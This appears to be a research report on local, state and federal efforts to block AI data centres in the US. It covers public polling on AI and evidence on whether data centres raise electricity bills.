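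Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, wrote that thirteen states held votes on data centres. Ten is more likely to be right, because Mahoney's article names ten states and Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, also gives that number.

Voters in ten Ohio cities and villages changed their charters to restrict large data centres, with more than 70% in favour in several of them. A charter works like a town's constitution, so a later council that wants a developer's tax revenue would need voters' approval to repeal the restriction, whereas it could repeal an ordinary zoning rule itself. Some of the votes rejected an existing project and others came before any developer had applied, so the number of measures is a poor guide to how many projects they ended.

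### Local moratoria

A moratorium is quicker than a ballot measure and easier for cautious officials to support, because they don't have to oppose data centres permanently. They can use the time to write rules on noise, water, power and distance from houses. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by August 2026 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), a legal alert by the law firm McGuireWoods, put the number of local governments with bans or restrictions at more than 100.

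The length of a moratorium matters most to a developer. Lysander, New York, approved a six-month moratorium in May 2026, at a meeting where more than 350 residents opposed a 300-megawatt project. A company can usually wait that long if it still expects a permit afterwards. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, chose 18 months. According to Data Center Watch, Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium through 2031 because of its limited water supply. Few customers who need computing capacity now will wait five years for it, so the Arkansas measure is effectively a ban.

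A proposed data centre can also prompt moratoria in other places nearby. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in Hermantown, across the state border in Minnesota. Superior's council had no power over the Hermantown project, but it could keep data centres out of Superior while the moratorium lasted.

### State halts and failed bills

A state government can block data centres at many sites at once, so it can come much closer than any county to causing the capacity shortage that The Economist's argument depends on. By June 2026, lawmakers in 14 states had considered a moratorium. The Rockefeller Institute, a public-policy research body in New York, listed the bills and their status on 8 June. The table shows some of these bills and later orders by two governors.

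| State | Smallest data centre covered | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | 20 megawatts | Until November 2027 | Passed, then vetoed on 24 April |
| New York (bill) | 20 megawatts | One year | Passed on 4 June, not yet law on 2 December |
| New York (order) | 50 megawatts | Until a state study is complete | In force from 14 July |
| Texas (order) | New grid connections | Until an audit is complete | Issued on 3 August |
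| Virginia | 1 megawatt | Until the grid has served all waiting projects, or July 2028 | Introduced |
| Pennsylvania | 25 megawatts | Three years | Introduced |
| Oklahoma | 100 megawatts | Until November 2029 | Introduced |
| Vermont | 100 megawatts | Until 2030 | Introduced |
| Georgia | No minimum | Until December 2028 | Introduced |

Maine nearly became the first state to pause permits for large data centres. Its bill, LD 307, would have stopped state and municipal permits for data centres of 20 megawatts or more until 1 November 2027, while a 13-member council studied where to put them. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. She supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project at a former paper mill in Jay, which had strong local backing, according to the Maine Governor's Office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*.

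On 29 April, the House of Representatives voted 72 to 65 to override the veto (Budion, 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto*). An override needs two-thirds of the votes in both chambers, so supporters in the House were 20 votes short. *Maine Legislature fails to reverse Janet Mills’ veto of data center ban* (Kail) also reported that the Senate voted 20 to 11 to uphold the veto. That is doubtful, because The Maine Wire (2026) reported that the House vote had settled the matter and that the Senate had upheld Mills' veto of a different bill. A majority of the House wanted the moratorium, and the governor objected only to the missing exemption. Her successor, Hannah Pingree, has called for a pause, so Maine may well adopt one in 2027.

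In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62 on 14 July 2026, imposing the first statewide halt in the country. The order directs the state's environmental agency to stop processing incomplete permit applications for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more. The halt lasts until another agency finishes a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and neighbouring communities. The press release gave a limit of one year, but the order contains no deadline, as the law firm Phillips Lytle (2026) pointed out.

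The order leaves several ways through:

- An application that the agency had declared complete before 14 July can continue.
- Local permits are unaffected, so a project that needs no discretionary permit from the state agency can go ahead.
- Data centres used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain kinds of research are exempt. MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* gives quantum computing, biomedical work and the Empire AI research consortium as examples.

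The legislature had passed a stricter bill on 4 June, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The bill would apply to data centres of 20 megawatts or more and create separate electricity and water rates for large data centres, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). On 2 December, Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (2026) reported that the bill had not yet reached Hochul and that residents and environmental groups were urging her to sign it.

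The Rockefeller Institute gives sizes for five recent New York proposals. They range from 180 to 635 megawatts, so the difference between the 20- and 50-megawatt thresholds doesn't affect them. The main questions for projects like these are whether they need a state environmental permit and how far their paperwork had got by 14 July.

In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered that no new data centres connect to the grid until the grid operator completed an audit. *Data Center Backlash Brings Thousands of Projects to a Screeching Halt* (Perrotta, 2026) reports that he claimed later in August that this had halted up to 1,800 projects. That number can't be compared with the trackers' counts, because it is the governor's own maximum and developers often request connections at several sites when they intend to build at only one.

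In July, Diode Ventures gave up a data centre near Cedar Creek Reservoir in Texas after telling county officials that the project did not meet Governor Abbott's directives or the community's expectations, according to the Texas Governor's Office's *East Texas Data Center Withdraws After Falling Short Of Governor Abbott’s Standards* (2026). The Texas Tribune (2026) described the area as heavily involved in water conservation. Local opposition and state policy both worked against the project, and the company may have found it easier to blame the governor's standards than to keep arguing with residents.

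Twelve of the 14 moratorium bills on the Rockefeller Institute's list had not moved beyond introduction by 8 June 2026, and New York was still the first state with a halt in July. Legislatures were more willing to regulate data centres than to stop them. Lawmakers filed about 200 data-centre bills in 46 states during the year, and 16 states enacted at least one, according to ION Analytics' *Data center moratorium threats, incentive pullbacks, energy costs* (2026). Besides moratoria, the bills mainly covered energy and water costs and cuts to financial incentives. Such laws can make a project more expensive without forbidding it.

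### The federal moratorium bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to stop data centre construction nationwide. They announced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June, the day before The Economist published its leader. The House bill had nine cosponsors, according to *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026).

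Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* covers any site, whatever its size, used to develop or run AI models "at scale". It also covers any site of more than 20 megawatts whose equipment can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of computers or cools the computers with liquid. This second test would cover buildings designed for AI even if their owners didn't describe them that way.

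The bill would stop data-centre construction and upgrades, including work already under way. It is far stricter than New York's order, which lets projects with complete applications proceed. The halt would end only when Congress had passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release, sharing AI's economic gains with workers, and protecting electricity customers, the climate and local communities. Those communities would gain the power to reject a data centre. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws, which partly answers the objection that construction would move abroad.

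Neither chamber of Congress has passed the moratorium bill. AP's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* described it in March as unlikely to advance in either chamber. The bill will lapse if it hasn't become law when the current Congress ends in January 2027, but its sponsors could then introduce it again.

### How developers respond

In Saline, Michigan, a developer overcame a refusal by suing the township. Related Digital wanted to build a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI on farmland that the township board refused to rezone in September 2025. The company argued that the refusal unlawfully excluded a legitimate use of land, and the township settled in October on terms that allowed the project to go ahead. Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* that residents voted against the $16 billion project and that construction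 began weeks later, though the decisive vote was the township board's.

A lawsuit like this puts a small government under pressure to settle. Even in Prince William County, which has a large tax base, legal costs reached seven figures, and a rural township might have to spend a large part of its budget to defend one zoning decision. A developer can get a settlement without being certain of winning in court, as long as the board thinks that losing would be worse than settling. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reported in August 2026 that more developers were suing and had begun to win.

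Developers have also asked states to override local refusals. A 2023 Michigan law set a precedent in energy by letting a state commission approve large wind and solar farms that local governments would otherwise block. On data centres, though, several governors moved in the opposite direction in 2026. DeSantis wanted to strengthen local governments' power to refuse them, and Hochul left local authority over permits unchanged. After the November votes, a legislator who proposes to overrule towns on data centres would be taking a considerable risk.

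Moving to another site is often simpler. According to Lichtenberg, hyperscalers see a blocked permit in rural Virginia as a reason to find another route. Moving works as long as the next county is willing and has power available. A new site still requires new land contracts, studies and hearings, and the developer may lose its place in the queue for a grid connection.

### Disputes outside America

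Opponents have stopped large projects in Europe by similar means, in some cases well before the AI boom. In February 2015 Apple announced two data centres, each costing about €850 million, at Athenry in Ireland and Viborg in Denmark. A few objectors challenged the Irish planning permission. The national planning board approved the project in 2016 and the High Court upheld the approval in 2017. Although Apple had won every ruling, the objectors sought a further appeal, and Apple abandoned the Irish project in May 2018. By then it had built the Danish data centre, so it still got much of its new European capacity.

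Meta planned to build the Netherlands' largest data centre at Zeewolde. The municipal council approved it in December 2021. A local party that opposed it won the council election in March 2022, and the Dutch Senate then urged the government not to sell the state-owned part of the site. Meta abandoned the project that July. The election left the approval in place, as in Prince William County, but it weakened political support for the project while Meta still needed the government to sell it land.

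### Which routes end a project

A defeat ends a project when no public body is able and willing to approve it in the time the developer can wait. Charter bans and multi-year moratoria are the most reliable ways to end a project, because they bind future councils or outlast the land contracts, but they apply only to one town or county. A refused rezoning ends the project if the developer accepts it, as many do when they have spent little, but the Saline case showed that a council's vote may not be final.

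Lawsuits by residents mostly delay data centres. They rarely lead to an outright ban, and a government that still wants the project can often correct the fault the court found. But a long delay can be enough to end a project, as Apple's withdrawal shows, and a court victory becomes final if the government has since turned against it. Elections on their own have the least direct effect, and they help opponents most when a project still needs another official decision.

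Short moratoria, water objections and grid audits also tend to delay projects or make them smaller. The effect of the statewide halts is uncertain. New York's would be an inconvenience if it ended after a year, but the order allows it to last longer, and a developer with a customer waiting has to choose a site before knowing how long the halt will last. Opponents have few ways to close a data centre once it is running, and none of the cases here led to the closure of a working one.

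## Do voters want AI banned, and does it change how they vote?

Most Americans are wary of AI and would oppose a data centre near their home. Far fewer want AI itself banned, and hardly any choose a candidate because of it. The Economist's leader cites polling in which about 40% support banning AI from most industries and AI ranks 29th among 39 election issues. Both figures are consistent with this pattern, but the 40% probably overstates support for a ban.

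### Where the 40% may have come from

No published report on the leader names the poll behind the 40%. The closest match is a survey by The Argument, an American magazine. It polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, about three weeks before the leader appeared (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The magazine asked whether they would support a ban on using AI to replace human workers, and repeated the question for a number of professions.

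Software engineering was the only profession in which more voters supported a ban than opposed it, by 44% to 41% (The Argument's *Americans want artisanal code*). That lead is within the poll's sampling error. Manufacturing was tied at 44% each, and in many other professions opponents led by at least ten points. On software engineering, 15% of voters took no side, and on manufacturing, 12%. If similar shares took no side on the other professions, a ban that trailed by ten points had 38% or 39% support, which a journalist could fairly round to "about 40%".

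If this was The Economist's source, the result differs from what the magazine told its readers. The question was about replacing workers, so a voter could support the ban and still want nurses or programmers to use AI as a tool. Also, 40% support for a ban in each of several professions doesn't mean that 40% of voters want a ban in most of them, because different voters may support each ban. Jain's own summary was that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries.

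Two other polls from the same month found much less support for a general ban. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 adults between 3 and 8 June. Given a list of policies, 17.7% chose banning the use of AI, while 39.9% chose taxing AI companies and data centres and paying the money out to all Americans. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) describes a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. Asked to choose between mandatory standards and an outright ban, 66% preferred the standards and 21% the ban.

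About one in five Americans want AI banned when polls also offer another way to restrict it. The share is higher when the question is about protecting a particular job and allows only a yes or no answer.

### Where 29th of 39 came from

The ranking matches a slide in *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), a presentation by Blue Rose Research, the polling firm run by David Shor. The slide places AI 29th out of 39 issues and shows that its importance had risen more than that of any other issue over the previous year. Blue Rose didn't give the ranking's question wording, date or sample. The surveys cited elsewhere in the presentation used online panels of between 2,716 and 8,559 people, and the most recent is from March 2026, so the ranking was probably at least three months old when The Economist used it.

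ZN.UA reported the rank but not the rise. Together they show an issue that few people put first but that was gaining faster than the rest. Even the rank is more significant than it sounds. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported from Blue Rose's polling that AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. If that comes from the same ranking, those three issues, which American candidates have fought over for decades, were in 30th place or lower.

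A rank also doesn't show how far apart the issues are. The issue in 29th place might be just behind the one in 15th, or so far behind that almost nobody mentions it. In The Argument's survey, which reports shares instead, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues.

### How people can dislike AI and vote on something else

The 40% measures attitudes to AI, while the 29th place measures salience, or how much the issue matters to people compared with others. A respondent can oppose AI, high rents and foreign wars all at once. But someone who can name only two issues has to leave out everything else they care about, so an issue that worries nearly everyone can still get very few mentions.

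Jain reported that 27% of voters in The Argument's survey thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and that 25% thought so but didn't name AI among their top issues. That leaves about 2% who expected extinction and named AI, or roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction. About one in 18 of the other voters named AI. These shares are approximate because the figures are rounded, but expecting extinction seems to have made people only slightly more likely to treat AI as a voting issue.

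Jain's title goes too far in saying that these voters "don't care". Someone struggling to pay for food and a doctor has good reason to name those first. In Blue Rose's December 2025 survey, 61% of respondents said life had become less affordable over the past year. It's also possible that many people agree extinction is likely when a pollster raises the subject, but otherwise never think about it.

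Some answers about jobs look equally unsettled. In Blue Rose's March survey, 56% of respondents were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year, but only 52% were concerned about a job loss for any reason. The second number should be at least as high as the first, because it includes jobs lost to AI. Mentioning AI apparently added to people's worry. A candidate can also add to it by mentioning AI in a speech, and an opponent can undo that effect by changing the subject.

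### How the question changes the answer

In five national polls with different wordings, between 55% and 77% of respondents said AI was moving too fast or should slow down (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*).

YouGov conducts a regular poll for The Economist. YouGov (2026) asked 1,549 adult citizens between 9 and 11 May, "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?", and 71% answered that it was moving too fast. Three weeks later, just before the leader came out, the figure was 65% in YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more*. The drop may not mean that opinion had softened, because the later question seems to have let people say that they didn't know. The published answers to it add up to only 88%, whereas those to the May question add up to 100%, with nobody unsure.

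The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, put a similar question to 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, and 64% chose "too fast" (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63% in February. The last column of the table excludes people who gave no opinion.

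| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure or no answer | Too fast, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research | 22–25 January | 57% | 26% | 2% | 15% | 67% |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% | 71% |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
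| Labow, for AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% |

On this measure, YouGov's two polls show a small rise instead of a fall. The Pew and AP-NORC results are ten points apart, though they look the same in a headline. A trend drawn from different pollsters' headline figures is likely to go in the wrong direction.

Offering a middle answer changes the results even more. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys to see whether the wording mattered. In Pew's, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the option in between. An ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in October asked a simpler question and found that 57% thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good (*Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society*, Political Wire, 2026). The negative share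 was five points higher than in Pew's survey, while the positive share was more than four times as high. The questions differed, but the comparison suggests that many people in the middle would call AI good if they had to choose.

More Americans are negative than positive about AI in Roser's five surveys and in nearly every other poll. Roser concluded that this holds however the pollster asks, but Blue Rose found an exception. When it asked about "the future development of Artificial Intelligence", 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic, whereas 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic about AI's long-term impact "on society as a whole". People may well believe that the technology will improve and that society will be worse for it.

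### Data centres and nuclear power stations

Gallup, an American polling firm, first asked about local data centres in March 2026. According to its *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 71% of Americans opposed having one built in their area, and 53% opposed a nuclear plant. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has peaked at 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,000 adults by telephone and asked both questions in the same form, but it gave each building a different purpose. It described the nuclear plant as "one of the ways to provide electricity for the U.S." and said the data centre was there "to support artificial intelligence, or AI, technology in the U.S." Some of the 18-point gap may therefore reflect opinions of AI rather than of the building. A question about a data centre for hospital records or online banking might have met less opposition.

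Still, other pollsters have found much the same. RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* reported an Economist/YouGov poll in which 60% of respondents opposed a new data centre in their community and 24% favoured one. Among people who took a side, 71% were opposed, compared with 72% in Gallup's poll. Gallup's overall figure for opposition was higher, at 71%, mostly because only 3% of its respondents took neither side, compared with 16% of YouGov's.

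Support for a ban depends more on the alternative offered than on which pollster asks. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* describes an experiment that varied this alternative. When it was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters wanted the ban. When the data centre came with mandatory safeguards, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% preferred to let the data centre go ahead. The safeguards covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and protections for workers, so the result doesn't show a developer which of them would win people over, but it suggests that a large minority of opponents would accept a data centre on some terms.

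In an April web survey, Gallup also asked people to explain their view. Half of the opponents mentioned resource use, with 18% each naming water and energy. About one in five mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the rest objected to AI itself. At least for opposition to a nearby building, this supports the Ukrainian version of the leader, in which electricity and water were the main reasons. Among supporters, 55% mentioned jobs.

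*Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (Morrone, 2026), however, reported a poll which found that only a small fraction of opponents live near a data centre. The poll, by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI companies, also found that outright opposition to data centres was not yet a majority view. This contradicts Gallup less than it seems to, because Gallup asked about the respondent's own area, and people often oppose projects nearby that they accept in general. By October, though, the ABC poll found that about two-thirds of respondents opposed new data centres anywhere in the country, and even more opposed local ones.

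### Party, age and country

Opposition to data centres crosses party lines. Gallup's categories add up to 75% of Democrats, 74% of independents and 63% of Republicans opposing one in their area. Republicans were also less opposed to nuclear power, so data centres were less popular than nuclear plants by a similar margin in both parties, 18 points among Democrats and 20 among Republicans.

Views on AI in general may be dividing by party. In the May Economist/YouGov poll, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast (YouGov, 2026). In the September AP-NORC poll, the shares were 76% and 54%, so almost all of the difference between the polls is among Republicans. The wording might explain some of this, since Labow described the AP-NORC question as being about AI in the US, which could remind Republicans of the competition with China. President Trump also publicly rejected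 calls to slow down in September, and voters often adopt their party leader's position.

Two other surveys support the idea of a growing partisan division. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reported that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans trusted AI to act in the public interest. Less than two years later, in September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that Democrats had become the more worried party, with 53% considering the risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

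In YouGov's May poll, young adults were more optimistic about AI than any other age group, and fewer of them thought it was moving too fast (64%, against 79% of people over 65). Yet 60% of young adults were worried that AI would replace jobs they or their families relied on, against 51% of all adults. In The Argument's survey, voters under 30 were on average 9.5 points more likely than those aged 45 to 64 to support banning AI from a profession. These answers are consistent if young people expect both to use AI and to compete with it for work. Their optimism may not last, since a survey by Gallup (2026) and Bentley University found that attitudes to AI became less favourable in 2026, most of all among young adults, after improving for two years.

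Using AI doesn't seem to remove the worry. Rutgers found that 48% of people who use AI every day were worried about it, almost the same as the 50% of all Americans. This counts against the idea, which Freiman drew from the leader, that people stop fearing a technology once it helps them in daily life. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reports, however, that weekly users were one of the few groups in which a majority (54%) favoured building data centres. This is weak evidence that use changes minds, because people who already like AI are more likely to use it.

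AI is more popular outside America. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) cited Stanford data in which 59% of respondents worldwide expected AI to do more good than harm in 2025, up from 55% a year earlier. Sanders' *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* quoted a Quinnipiac University poll in which 55% of Americans expected it to do more harm than good. American opinion has also worsened, unlike opinion worldwide. Axios reported that negative views in YouGov's American polling had risen from 34% to just over 50% in three years.

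Opinion also differs within the West. According to Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*, people in English-speaking countries want to restrain a technology they already consider harmful, while many in continental Europe haven't made up their minds and want guardrails in the meantime.

### What voters did in November 2026

In the midterm elections on 3 November, the side opposing data centres won 40 of the 41 local ballot measures. But in a post-election survey by Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, AI came last among the reasons people gave for their vote. Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, said in a Newsweek discussion a week later that 1% of people had named AI (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

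A ballot measure covers one subject, so someone who came to vote because of grocery prices still has to answer yes or no on data centres, and can do so without caring much about the issue. In an election for Congress, the same person has one vote to cover prices, immigration, the president and everything else. AI affects that vote only if it matters more to the voter than those issues, or if the voter otherwise rates the candidates equally. A public that strongly opposes data centres but hardly thinks about them would produce these two results.

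Cygnal's 1% does not show that AI became less important after June, when 6% named it in The Argument's survey, because the questions were different. The Argument asked about issues in general and let voters name two, while Cygnal asked what had driven a vote already cast. The ballot measures aren't a national sample, because towns voted on data centres where the subject was already controversial, and people there were probably more interested than most.

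The parties gave voters little reason to choose between them on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. The opposition party would normally hope to benefit from such a rating, but a voter who is angry about AI and trusts neither party has no obvious way to express that anger by choosing between them, and may vote on another issue or stay at home.

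That could change after the election. Cygnal also asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, and respondents put AI companies and data centres in the same group as health insurers and drug companies, which American politicians have attacked for years. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, thought voters felt that the world was changing faster and slipping out of their control, and were not angry about any one thing AI had done. If he is right, a law on water use or electricity prices would do little to calm them.

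### Why politicians took it up anyway

The Economist expected politicians to exploit the subject once people lost jobs to automation, but many did so sooner. By the summer of 2026 governors of both parties had restricted data centres, and Ortutay and Sanders wrote in October that data centres had become prominent in major races.

Low salience doesn't prevent this, because opposing a data centre loses a politician very few votes. In Gallup's survey, 48% were strongly against one in their area and 7% strongly in favour. Even among Republicans, strong opponents outnumbered strong supporters by 39% to 9%. A governor who sides with the opponents pleases some people who care a great deal and annoys few besides developers, building workers and towns that want the tax revenue. The pollster Shaw, commenting on the Fox News survey, called opposition to data centres "a short-term win" and added that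 attitudes to AI and its regulation were still fluid.

National politicians have been freer to ignore the majority. Trump argued in September that America had to stay ahead of China, but in the AP-NORC poll slightly under half of adults considered competing with China highly important. About eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control and of protecting workers. AI ranked last among the issues that drove votes, and there is little sign that this difference in priorities hurt his party in November.

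There is some evidence that campaigning on AI could win votes. Blue Rose tested more than 1,000 political videos in survey experiments between January 2025 and March 2026, and found that populist messages about AI increased support for Democrats more than messages about other topics did. In its example, the speaker warns that AI will eliminate most jobs and promises a guaranteed job, free health care and protection from losing one's home, at the expense of companies and billionaires. Promises like those might be popular without any mention of AI. Respondents also watched the videos because a pollster asked them to, and heard no reply from the other side, so the effect in a real campaign would probably be smaller.

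Jain compared AI with abortion. Most Americans had opposed ending the constitutional right to abortion, but polls showed little sign of how much Republicans would suffer until the Supreme Court ended it in 2022. The comparison supports The Economist's view that an issue voters rank low can rise quickly. It is imperfect, though, because the ruling came on a single day and everyone knew who was responsible. Job losses from AI would more likely come company by company, with employers and economists disagreeing over the cause. Voters might take years to blame AI, or might blame something else.

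## Are the complaints about bills, water and jobs correct?

Some of the complaints are correct in particular places, but few hold for the United States as a whole. Data centres have raised electricity costs for households on the grid that serves the mid-Atlantic states, but up to 2024 they probably didn't raise the average American's bill. They use little water nationally, though one data centre can strain the supply of a town or river basin. AI has not reduced total employment, but young people in some occupations seem to be finding it harder to get work. Opponents who say that data centres create few permanent jobs are right almost everywhere.

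The Economist's forecast depends partly on whether these complaints are correct. Better information might win some people over if they are wrong about their electricity bills, but if they are right, they will probably keep objecting until someone changes who pays.

### How a data centre changes other people's bills

A new large customer can affect its neighbours' bills in several ways:

- It raises the wholesale price of energy. Grid operators use the cheapest power stations first and add dearer ones as demand rises. In a competitive market the dearest station needed sets the price for all of them.
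- It can raise the price of capacity. Some grids also pay power stations to be available in future years, and set the payment by auction. The operator decides how much to buy from a forecast, which can include data centres that nobody has built yet.
- It may need new power lines and substations. Regulators often let the grid company recover the cost from all its customers.
- It helps to pay for the existing system. Poles, wires and power stations cost much the same however much electricity flows through them, so an extra customer leaves less for each of the others to pay.

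Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $600 million a year and sells 10 million megawatt-hours, each of which costs it another $40 in energy, so its customers pay an average of $100 per megawatt-hour. A megawatt-hour is 1,000 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an American household uses in a month. If a data centre buys another million megawatt-hours, the fixed cost of each falls from $60 to about $54.50. The average price then falls to about $96.50 if the energy cost rises to $42, but increases to about $104.50 if the energy cost rises to $50. New power lines would add to the fixed costs and make a price increase more likely.

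Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) argue in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* that, as long as companies are free to build new capacity, extra demand lowers the average price of electricity if supplying one more unit reliably costs less than the current average. They think this was true nearly everywhere in America until recently. It stops being true when power stations and lines become scarce, so extra demand can raise prices in the future even where it lowered them in the past.

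### What data centres did to bills up to 2025

American households are right that electricity has become more expensive. Residential rates rose by 33% between 2019 and 2025, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures reported by Utility Dive (2026). Most of that was general inflation. After adjusting for inflation, the average price for all customers was 3% higher than in 2019 and 6% lower than in 2010. But bills have taken a growing share of income since 2023, especially among the poorest fifth of customers. A third of households earning under $50,000 spend at least 5% of their income on electricity, so an increase of a few dollars matters to them.

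The largest increase was in California, where prices rose by more than 6 cents per kilowatt-hour after inflation. Data centres contributed little to that increase. The laboratory pointed to spending on the grid, much of it to prevent wildfires, and to falling sales.

Watten and his co-authors tried to isolate the effect of data centres on electricity prices. Simply comparing states can mislead, because developers may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap. The researchers therefore used the length of the interstate highways that the government planned for each state in 1947. They argued that, after allowing for each state's population and economic output, these plans were connected with electricity prices only through their influence on where companies later put data centres. They estimated that a 10% increase in data-centre capacity lowered residential prices by about 0.4%.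 Over 2019 to 2024, that meant rates 6% lower for the average customer than they would otherwise have been.

The size of this estimate is doubtful. Data centres used about 4.5% of American electricity in 2024. Even if all of that demand had been new, cost nothing to supply and been charged at the same rates as everyone else's, sharing the fixed costs more widely would have lowered the average price by only about 4.5%. The highway plans also predict the location of data centres rather weakly, and they may have affected prices in other ways, such as by attracting factories. Two of the three authors work at EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electricity companies, which benefit from rising demand. The direction of the result is easier to accept, because Virginia's prices rose by about the average amount even though data centres use over 20% of its electricity, a larger share than in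 any other state.

By contrast, data centres raised wholesale electricity prices by 2% to 6% nationally, according to *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. The paper modelled which power stations would have run in each hour from 2021 to 2025 if there had been no data centres. In the region that includes northern Virginia, the increase was about $5 per megawatt-hour, or more than 10%. In Texas, which has the second-largest concentration of data centres, it was less than $1, probably because companies there had built so many new power stations.

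This doesn't contradict the finding on household rates, since the Dallas model leaves out the saving from shared fixed costs. It also holds the supply of power stations constant, so it excludes those companies built because they expected data centres.

Local studies find small increases in electricity prices. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) describes a Georgia Tech working paper which found that retail rates rose slightly on average after a county's first data centre opened. Ryu and Hiatt (2026), of the University of Southern California, measured the part of the wholesale price that comes from congested power lines. *Don't Blame the Data Centers* reports their finding that this part rose by $2.30 per megawatt-hour in the year after the first data centre opened at a point on the grid. That would add about $2 to a household's monthly bill if the supplier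 passed on the full increase.

The complaint that data centres had already raised everybody's bills doesn't hold nationally, at least up to 2024. That period doesn't include one large increase, which reached customers only in the middle of 2025.

### The capacity auctions at PJM

PJM runs the grid and electricity market for 13 states and the District of Columbia. Its territory includes Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market. PJM normally buys capacity three years ahead, and its auction prices rose to a record for the year that began in June 2025.

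Monitoring Analytics (2026), PJM's independent market monitor, estimated what wholesale power would have cost if data centres had not affected those auctions. In the first half of 2026, the total cost was $114.50 per megawatt-hour, and without that effect it would have been $103.40. From January to July, the difference was $10.48, or 9% of the total, according to Utility Dive (2026). These estimates exclude any effect data centres had on the price of energy itself or on transmission costs.

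Data centres were still not the main reason wholesale costs jumped in 2026. The total cost per megawatt-hour rose by about $37 from the same seven months of 2025, so the capacity charge for data centres could explain at most 28% of the increase.

Data centres added $29.4 billion to capacity costs in PJM's last four main auctions, which totalled $63.6 billion, according to Utility Dive. Most of the $29.4 billion was for data centres that did not yet exist. In the December 2025 auction, data centres accounted for $6.5 billion, of which Utility Dive attributed about $6.2 billion to ones not yet built. If residents stop such a project after an auction, customers may still have to pay for the capacity that PJM bought for it. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* (Howland, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the market monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM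 to postpone its December auction until it had taken data centres out of the forecast.

E3, an energy consulting firm, sees a smaller role for data centres. It attributed about half of the price rise between the 2024/25 and 2025/26 auctions to growing demand, and the rest to causes such as power-station closures and changes in the auction rules (E3). The two estimates measure different things, because E3 divided up the increase between two auctions while the monitor removed data centres from the total. In an earlier study for Virginia's legislature, E3 also found no sign that households had subsidised data centres in the past.

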